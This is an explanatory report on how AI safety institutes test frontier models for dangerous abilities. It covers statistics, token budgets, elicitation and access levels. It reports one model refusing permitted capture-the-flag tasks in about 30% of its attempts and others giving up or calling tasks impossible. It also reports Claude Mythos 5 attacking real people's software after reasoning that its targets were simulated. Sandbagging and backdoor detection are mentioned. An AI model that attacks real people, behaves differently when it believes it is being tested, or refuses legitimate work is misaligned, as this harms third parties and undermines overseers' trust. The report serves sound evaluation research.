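Researchers measure a medical test's sensitivity by trying it on patients known to have the disease. Testers of AI models would need models with a known dangerous ability, preferably one hidden from them by someone else, and would have to record how often they found it. AISI has done something similar for one narrow problem, in an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance on a test). For most dangerous-capability tests no comparable figure exists, so a reader usually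 cannot tell which row of the table applies.

### What error bars leave out

The error bars on a published score may not cover all of the testers' uncertainty, because what they cover depends on what they are meant to measure. Future Ethics, a website that summarises a NIST report on the statistics of AI testing, explains that evaluators often confuse accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark with accuracy on the wider class of questions it represents. They also calculate error bars with methods that do not suit the quantity they report.

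An estimate of a model's accuracy on a fixed set of tasks is uncertain only because results vary by chance from run to run. Extending the estimate to the wider class of tasks adds uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so the error bar should usually be wider. After ten failures on each of 30 tasks, testers know quite precisely how the model does on those 30, but much less about how it would do on another task of the same kind.

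Neither kind of error bar accounts for poor elicitation. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, thousands of runs of GPT-4 Turbo with the original scaffolding would have given a very narrow error bar around 5%, far below the 71% that better scaffolding achieved. That error bar would have been correct for the original set-up, but it would not have shown what the model could do with better tools.

Error bars also depend on the assumption that the test tasks resemble real ones, but attackers may approach a problem in ways the testers never considered. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task may look safe, yet may be able to learn the missing parts from information in a user's prompt. A pass-or-fail score of zero does not distinguish such a model from one that was far from succeeding. Recording how far each attempt got helps, though a middling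 average can hide a complete success, as it did with Kimi K3.

### What AISI's statistical tools can repair

AISI has published two tools for some of these problems. HiBayES, described by Luettgau and colleagues, analyses results after a test. It groups attempts by task, tasks by subject area, and subject areas by model. When a group has little data, its estimate also draws on data from similar groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES even for tests with fewer than 20 results, which matters because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

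In the paper's comparisons, conventional standard errors were narrower than the HiBayES intervals, so they overstated certainty. HiBayES also prevents a large benchmark from dominating the overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average of all the answers was about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions, while HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two scores.

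*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with alternatives, including one that repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the layered models' estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The comparison is part of the same software project, so its support is not fully independent.

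HiBayES can estimate the effect of a prompt, tool or reasoning setting only if the testers varied it. In the GAIA study, the team ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview only without extended reasoning. The estimated effect of reasoning on those two models was indistinguishable from zero, as one would expect since neither was tested with it. Someone who saw only the estimates might wrongly conclude that more reasoning would not help these models.

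The other tool, optstop, determines when to end a test. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says this is needed because some frontier tests now use hundreds of millions of tokens and fast release cycles leave less time to run them. While a test runs, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking.

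*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) ran nine tests to completion, each with about 2,000 trials, and checked where optstop would have stopped them early. Optstop would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The reduction was largest for tests with graded scores, because a graded result gives more information than a pass or fail.

Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare. After a long run of failures, the interval is narrow and close to zero, even though the first success may not have happened yet. When estimated performance falls below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that sampling continues. The nine tests did not trigger this safeguard, since even the lowest score was about 5%.

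Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on simulated data with a nominal success rate of 1% (the actual rate in the data was 0.65%). Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, sampling continued for 910 trials and gave an estimate of 0.8%. But the simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, while the released version applies it only below 1%. Because the early estimate was 2.7%, the released version might not have applied the safeguard in time.

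The tool's pass-or-fail model also does not allow the success rate on any task to fall below 0.25%, or 2,500 successes in a million attempts. In simulations where the true rate was zero, the intervals never included zero, so the tool slightly overstated the danger. For mid-range rates, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch acknowledges that optstop treats repeated attempts at a task as interchangeable, which inflates the effective sample size.

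One of the paper's checks shows how much dependence between trials can matter. Pilditch reordered the data from six of the tests 15 times each and found that the early-stopped interval contained the full-run score in all 90 cases. If the 90 cases were independent, the zero-event formula would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3.3%. But 15 reorderings of the same data are closely related, and counting each set of 15 as one trial would raise the limit to 39%. The appropriate limit lies somewhere between the two.

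### How much weight a weak negative deserves

Testers who look for a danger and don't find it have still learned something, even if their methods are imperfect, and Bayes' rule shows how much. If there are no false alarms, a clean result multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − s, where s is the test's sensitivity. A test with 20% sensitivity multiplies the odds by 0.8, and one with 90% sensitivity multiplies them by 0.1. It would take about ten independent clean tests at 20% sensitivity to lower the odds as much as one at 90%.

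Testers can still use a clean result when they are unsure of the test's sensitivity. If they think sensitivities of 20% and 90% are equally likely, they can use the average, 55%, and a clean result then lowers a 10% prior to 4.8%. However, this estimate depends on the testers' opinion of their own methods, and a team that was sure of 90% would report 1.1% on the same evidence.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. The arithmetic supports this when the test's sensitivity is low or unknown, but if a test with a proven sensitivity of 90% found nothing, that would be strong evidence that the ability is absent. They doubt, more fundamentally, that anyone could prove such a figure for abilities that no human knows how to elicit. Even for misuse, where testers would only need to outdo human attackers, they think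 current tests fall short.

The usefulness of a weak test also depends on the prior probability that the model poses a new danger. For a model clearly less capable than products already on the market, that probability may be only 1%, and a clean result from a test with 20% sensitivity lowers it to 0.8%. The decision to release such a model hardly depends on the test. For a model that has just set records in the relevant field, the prior might be 50%, and the same result would lower it to 44%.

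## How limits on time and computing lower the measured ability

A test can miss an ability because the testers stopped the model too soon. Most agent tests limit each attempt by tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), steps or hours. When an attempt reaches the limit, the scoring software records a failure, as it would for a model that could not even start the task. A reader who sees only the score may conclude that the model cannot do the task, when it ran out of tokens, steps or time.

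Suppose a successful attempt would take κ tokens and the cap is B. Then

score = 1 if κ ≤ B, and 0 if κ > B

A model that needs 12 million tokens to complete a task scores zero under a cap of 10 million. Repeating the attempt will not raise the score unless the model happens to find a shorter route. In the sensitivity formula, a low cap reduces h, the chance that the testers' methods can bring out the ability at all.

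A limit on the number of attempts can hide a rare success, such as Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts. More attempts would fix this, but only a higher token cap can help a model that needs more tokens. A shortage of working days can force testers to limit both attempts and tokens, and it leaves less time to improve prompts and tools.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines a model's success rate under a stated procedure, set of tasks, environment, software and budget. It treats the measured rate as an estimate for that whole combination, not as a property of the model.

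### AISI's study with Irregular

Until late 2025, extra tokens seldom changed the results of cyber tests because many models lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that newer models do not fit this pattern.

AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Runs this long exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. AISI therefore used compaction, which fits more of the run's history into that window.

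The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each equal gain took more tokens than the last. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

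The sample was large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates. AISI and Irregular also could not fully separate the models' improvement from the contribution of the scaffolding. The study covered only cyber tasks, so it did not show whether larger budgets matter as much in other domains.

### Gains across seven benchmarks

In June, a team mostly from AISI took up that question in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, giving every model the same simple scaffolding, compaction and up to 999 chances to submit an answer in each run. Each model had five runs per task with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five without feedback. The team also reused AISI's existing data from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The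 Last Ones.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
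| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains have margins of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks. The gains on the software tests are small, but the usual budgets there were already large, so tokens may still matter. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary post from July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The results are compatible because McFadyen and colleagues start at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. A testing body limited to 1 million tokens per attempt would miss most of what larger budgets reveal.

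A low score is more likely to reflect the budget when many runs hit the token limit. When models received no feedback, 34% of TerminalBench runs used up their tokens, compared with 8% on SWE-Bench Pro and none on HealthBench. The rest stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer. Published results seldom include enough information for a reader to check why runs ended. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources of benchmark results gave no token limit. For its cyber tests, AISI's own 2024 blog post about o1 disclosed none of the six settings that McFadyen and colleagues looked for.

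Testers can also understate an ability by dividing a budget badly, even if the total stays the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the same budget into ten short runs instead of one long run raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents first gain from a longer session, but after a few compactions they improve no faster than they would by starting again. On one packing puzzle with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones.

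McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model could not identify which one. This rule is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked. It overstates a model's ability more on questions whose answers a user cannot check.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed cap does not affect all tasks equally. For its July post, AISI compared 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For each task it took the fewest tokens that any agent had used to succeed and set them against the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is a power law:

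tokens needed = c × (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

Doubling the time a task takes a human multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2, so a task ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. By the doubling estimate, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, rather than about a thousand times as many, so AISI's figures are only rough orders of magnitude.

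A cap on time or computing cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for risk. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its 20-hour network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks by any model, including Mythos Preview.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising token use. Models may be taking on larger tasks, or they may be using more computing relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. The power law describes the first. If its exponent α is close to 1, a 20-hour task needs about 20 times the tokens of a one-hour task, and the cost relative to human labour stays about the same. Testers who add longer tasks without raising the token cap therefore give the model fewer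 tokens for each hour of work.

The fit includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out any task that needed more tokens than anyone allowed, which probably makes the estimated exponent too low. The scatter is also wide, and better models can need fewer tokens than the rule of thumb predicts. AISI estimated six tasks in its suite at eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens.

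### What a larger budget does to the time horizon

AISI summarises ability on its cyber suite with a time horizon. An 80% horizon of two hours means a model should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

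If tokens were the only constraint, the power law would predict that a budget 20 times as large extends the longest feasible task by a factor of 20^(1/α), or between 20 and 72. The measured increases were sixfold and sevenfold, so the models also had trouble with longer tasks for other reasons, or the suite had too few long tasks to show the full effect.

The second explanation is plausible. In May, AISI wrote that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and that, without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI added longer tasks before July, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon is strong, but the exact length is much less certain.

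AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for tracking progress because it makes results comparable over time and lowers success rates enough to calculate a horizon, although the best models still score near 100% on the longest tasks. It acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Because newer models gain more from a larger budget, using the same cap for every model can also hide part of the difference between them. For models released over the year to July, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

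METR pointed out in July 2026 that measuring an agent's progress part-way through a long run is not the same as giving it a short run, because an agent that knows its budget is small may plan differently. METR does not know how large this effect is. Where AISI took low-budget scores from longer runs, those scores could be somewhat too low, which would exaggerate the benefit of extra tokens.

### When a low score is more informative

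On HealthBench, scores for all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget to 10 million, scores rose by only 0.3 points, so the token cap is unlikely to explain a low score on this benchmark. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

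Even so, the levelling-off applies to one way of using the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted how often a model's HealthBench score was above the median. One long run did so 50% of the time, while the best of ten shorter runs with the same total budget did so 78% of the time. A user who could recognise the best answer would therefore get more from the model than a single run suggests. Different scaffolding might also help, and the automatic grader, GPT-4o-mini, may have missed some improvements.

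*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also reports that performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. But that number has grown over time. McFadyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off earlier and most later ones kept improving.

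AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which raising the budget no longer increases a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. If a model fails on a budget below the minimum, the run may only have been too short. A failure above the minimum is better evidence of the model's ability, because more tokens of the same kind would probably not have changed the result.

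AISI has not published a finished rule. McFadyen and colleagues do have a test of whether a score is still rising at the largest budget B:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points, and g estimates the gain in score from a tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. On AISI's capture-the-flag suite, g was still above 1 for all ten models at 50 million tokens.

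Each model had 355 runs (71 tasks with five runs each), so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to put g above 1. A score that is "still rising" by this measure might rise much further or hardly at all. A handful of long runs without a late success is also weak evidence that the score has levelled off. Even if 20 such runs were independent, the zero-event formula would allow a late-success rate of up to 14%.

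Testers also cannot safely reuse a minimum budget from an older model, because newer models tend to keep improving at larger budgets. They have to check the minimum on the new model by extending at least some runs well beyond the budget they hope will be enough.

### The price of a long test

If a testing body runs a suite of 78 cyber tasks with ten attempts each and allows 50 million tokens per attempt, the 780 attempts could use up to 39 billion tokens. In its March study, AISI reported an average cost of around $10 per run at this limit and a maximum below $60.

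| Assumed cost per attempt | Basis | Cost of 780 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | AISI's average | $7,800 |
| $60 | Upper limit of AISI's reported costs | $46,800 |
| $6,250 | Every token charged at Mythos Preview's output price | $4.9 million |

The last row follows a calculation in Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), which put the cost of one 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones at $12,500. That is almost certainly far too high as a general price, because AISI's budgets count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and reading is cheaper. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 per run for the same network. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026) reports later AISI figures of about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and an estimated $46 for an open-weight model from the GLM family.

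Costs for newer models are of the same order of magnitude. *AgentTime* (2026) used 3,442 agent attempts in one experiment, and model use for the whole study was worth about $86,000. In one set of 666 attempts, the average cost per attempt was about $4.50 with OpenAI's Sol, $13.50 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and $18 with OpenAI's Astra. At $18 each, the 780 attempts would cost about $14,000. This is only a check on the scale of the costs, because the tasks were different and the runs did not have AISI's 50-million-token limit.

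Even $46,800 is less than 0.5% of the US center's annual budget of $10 million. Money becomes a tighter limit when testers repeat the exercise. Running just one cyber suite in five different set-ups for each of 40 models would cost about $1.6 million at AISI's average price. Longer tasks add to the cost. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which models rebuild existing programs, one recent model used up to a billion tokens.

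A realistic budget also depends on what an attacker would pay. The testers of o1 noted in 2024 that they had spent less on the model than a human doing the same work would cost. A serious attacker could spend more. AISI adds that falling token prices will let more people afford larger token budgets, so a budget that is realistic today may be too small later.

Testers can do many runs at once, so calendar time need not limit the runs themselves. The 780 attempts in *AgentTime* averaged about half an hour each. Even if each had taken ten hours, testers running 100 at a time would finish in a little over three days. Improving the set-up is harder to speed up, because staff have to run a pilot, read the results, fix what went wrong and run it again.

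Reading test transcripts is slow. Many transcripts from AISI's earlier cyber tests, which had a cap of 2.5 million tokens, were longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 40 minutes to read a transcript of that length and 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, to read 780 of them. CAISI calls manual review potentially "prohibitively time-consuming" and warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. Writing long tasks and timing experts on them also takes skilled labour, and AISI had only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

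A shortage of skilled staff is probably the tightest limit on a test like this one, and a short deadline makes it worse. Ten thousand dollars will pay for hundreds more attempts but not much expert time to find out why the first ones failed.

### Elicitation takes skilled work

Extra tokens help only if the rest of the set-up works. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, is a checklist for finding a better set-up and showing that it is better. Under the protocol, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and separate the tasks used for tuning from those used for testing.

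The practical part of elicitation covers prompts, tools and scaffolding. Researchers find and fix severe failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try prompting techniques that might help. They report unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI says elicitation can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing in training.

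A checklist makes elicitation more consistent, but evaluators cannot use it to decide when to stop. AISI describes some elicitation practices as evolving norms and relies on a working group to develop them. It also adjusts elicitation to the type of user it is simulating, since a novice and a well-funded team would not get the same results from a model. A modest set-up can therefore be appropriate for a claim about novices but much too weak for a claim about the model's full ability.

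Guidelines from METR (2024) separate "spurious" failures, such as those caused by a broken tool, from "real" ones, which come from the model's own shortcomings. Testers may fix the cause of a spurious failure even during the final test, or count the run as a success. For real failures, they should try to improve the model on the practice tasks but leave any remaining failures in the final score. Without this rule, testers could keep correcting the model until it passed. Someone still has to read a failed run and judge what caused it.

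AISI's transcript review from October 2025 showed how much a score can leave out. It covered 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The models, which AISI did not name, were released between February 2024 and May 2025. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once, and the success rates alone gave no sign of a serious fault.

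Staff first read a sample of failed attempts. They then measured the length and contents of the transcripts, searched for key phrases and had another language model label individual messages. One model, which AISI calls B4, refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. The transcripts of those attempts ran to about 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of an apology and a refusal, so a larger token budget would have produced more refusals. The model often entered its refusal in the tool for submitting answers, and called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

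If the refusals fell at random across easy and hard tasks, a measured success rate of 20% for such a model would correspond to about 29% in the attempts it did not refuse. AISI could not confidently make that correction because it did not know whether the refusals were random. It concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks B4 had not attempted.

Other faults were less obvious. Three older models from the same developer often stopped after a first try and asked for help, gave the user instructions or said the task was impossible. Fewer than 75% of their messages used a tool, although nearly all of them should have in this set-up. Two models from the other developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". The newest models had few of these problems in the tasks that AISI scanned closely, but 10% of one model's transcripts still contained a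 refusal phrase.

Automated scanning makes such checks affordable. AISI paid about £300 to scan 90 failed attempts for a list of warning signs. At that rate, scanning 780 similar transcripts would cost about £2,600, and 50-million-token runs would cost more. AISI later worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for such scanning. People still need to check the scanner's labels, and in the 2025 study AISI only spot-checked them. AISI also did not rerun the tests after removing the refusals, so the review showed that B4's score was unreliable but not how much higher it should have been.

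## What testers miss when developers limit access

Testers can examine only what the developer gives them, however long the test runs. They may get only the product any customer can use, or they may also get a version without refusals, the model's internal files, and conversations with the people who built it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three broad levels of access. Testers with black-box access send inputs and see only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers everything, including training data and development documents.

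### Access to the model

When testers can use only the public interface, a success shows what an ordinary customer could get from the product with its safeguards in place. A failure is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have refused. Suppose a model would succeed in 10% of attempts at a task if it never refused, but it refuses 80% of the time, at random. Its measured success rate falls to 2%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 65% to 18%. If the model always refuses, no number of attempts will reveal the ability.

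A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, removes most of the ambiguity about whether a model is unable to help or is refusing. Testers can then make claims about what the underlying model can do, whether or not today's users can access those capabilities. This matters because users find ways around refusals, and anyone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing. Without a helpful-only version, a finding that the model gave no useful help with a biological weapon is weak evidence that it could not have helped. Testers also need the release version to measure how well the public product refuses.

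Many products also have safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers. If testers can switch these on and off separately, they can see which one stopped an attack. Otherwise, they see only that the attack failed, and cannot tell whether the product has several working protections or a single filter around a model that would have complied. They also have to defeat each layer before they can examine the next. In its 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent, the US center's team at first dismissed two serious flaws because other protections blocked their use.

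Testers who can fine-tune a model (train it further on examples they choose) can test what a determined user could turn it into. Without fine-tuning, they cannot rule out that a model that fails under every prompt would succeed after a little specialist training. If the model still fails after competent training in the subject, that is much better evidence that it lacks the ability. Fine-tuning access matters most when a developer sells fine-tuning to customers or plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Developers can offer this access through an interface while keeping the model on their own computers.

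Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text can help explain why they fail or misbehave. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation and studied the model's reasoning. They found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

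If the testers had seen only the model's actions, they would have known about the attack but not the faulty justification. However, the reasoning text is not a reliable record of motives. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. When a model behaves well and testers cannot read its reasoning, they can do little to check whether its reason for behaving well would also apply outside the test.

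Testers who hold the weights can run the model as often as their own computers allow, train it however they like, and examine its internal signals as it works. This access matters most for claims about behaviour that ordinary inputs never trigger. Since 2025, the US center's remit has included looking in foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular input. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and testers who can only send prompts have almost no chance of finding it. Testers with the weights can also search inside the model for signs of a backdoor, although current methods may miss one.

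### Access to the developer's evidence

A developer's own test results help outside testers check their own set-up. If the company measured 60% on a set of tasks and the government team measured 40%, the team's prompts or tools are probably at fault. Without the company's figure, the team could mistake 40% for the model's limit. Agreement between the two results is less informative, since both teams may have missed the same technique for raising the score.

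Outsiders who can see internal results can check the developer's safety argument as well as test the model. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the claims in Anthropic's February risk report about automated research, the risk that AI systems take over much of the work of developing better AI. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The argument relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey about the use of its models. METR had seen only some of this material, through other projects with the company. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so the reviewers could compare the full argument with the public version.

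Interviews with staff can fill gaps in the documents. A tester can ask how the company produced a figure, which prompts worked best, or what went wrong in an experiment that nobody wrote up. Without interviews, a tester who finds no problem in the files has only weak evidence that employees know of none. But employees' estimates can also be poor evidence. METR thought the survey in the February report showed little about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Interviews allow more probing than questionnaires, but they still depend on the candour of the staff the company makes available.

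### What AISI asked for in 2024

In 2024 the AI Security Institute set out what it needed for high-quality tests:

- a helpful-only version of the model, alongside the version for release
- the ability to turn safeguards on and off
- access to fine-tuning
- regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, before and during the test
- information about the model's abilities, elicitation techniques and planned safeguards, and the company's internal results

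The list did not include the weights or the reasoning text. The institute also wanted enough time to check its work and report back before release. It wanted some protection for its tests too, such as a guarantee that the developer would not log them, since logged questions could end up in a later model's training data.

Public accounts since then cover only parts of this list. The US center often receives versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access to its safeguards in 2025. The work on Mythos 5 shows that AISI has studied the reasoning of at least one closed model. AISI has announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

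It is less clear whether either body can routinely fine-tune closed models or see developers' internal results. Hurel and colleagues note that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but that total does not show how many were provided in a helpful-only version. Neither body appears to have published a list of the access it had for each model. When a test finds no dangerous capability, readers therefore often cannot tell which explanations for the model's failure the testers were able to rule out.

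### The version tested and the version released

According to Hurel and colleagues, testers typically run pre-deployment tests on development checkpoints, before the developer has finished the model. The early o1, with its tool-use faults, was one such checkpoint. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview solved the Cooling Tower range, which the first checkpoint AISI tested had failed to solve.

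To gain time, the AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model that is available earlier and sufficiently similar to the release model. It said that how to define "sufficiently similar" and how to check that the results carry over are open scientific questions. A proxy would suit slow work, such as expert red-teaming and studies of human users, which may not fit into the last weeks before a release.

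The cost is an additional source of uncertainty. Let p be the chance that the proxy is dangerous after a clean test, and u the chance that later development adds the dangerous ability to a model that lacked it. If later work never removes the ability, then

P(released model is dangerous) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − u)

With a prior of 10% and a test with 90% sensitivity, p is 1.1%. If u is 5%, the chance for the released model is 6.0%. Even a perfect test of the proxy would leave 5%, so beyond some point testers gain more by checking the final version than by studying the proxy further. They could run the same quick automated tests on both versions. A large rise in the score would suggest that the earlier clean result no longer applies. Similar average scores would be only partly reassuring, because the new version might have gained a dangerous skill the quick tests do not cover.

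A positive result from a proxy applies to the final version more reliably than a negative one. If the proxy can plan an attack, the developer would need a reason to think the final version cannot. Results from safeguard tests transfer least, because developers can change refusals and filters until release.

The released version can change as well. The AI Security Institute listed events that might call for a new test, such as a major update, a longer context window, new tools like web search, or a fine-tuning service. Outsiders can also change what a model can do by publishing a better agent framework or a new way around its safeguards.

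### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's work in the autumn of 2026 illustrates what much deeper access can yield. METR, which is not a government body, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a question nobody could answer by testing a single model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, which comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

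METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

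When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about this too. Eleven weeks of access let METR study a question that outsiders could hardly have studied, but its answer was imprecise.

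The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the evaluators, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst might have read it differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can find out.

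The same access changed how METR saw one of Anthropic's own negative findings. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

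The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but it would also have been consistent with 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Claude Mythos 5.1: a release without a British test

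Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September 2026. It did not give AISI the model first, and gave no public reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

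Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI may have been an isolated one. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a British government spokesperson who said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier. Some British officials suspected instead that American companies were becoming more protectionist, in line with the Trump administration. The Next Web suggested judging between these explanations by whether Anthropic gave AISI its next frontier model before release.

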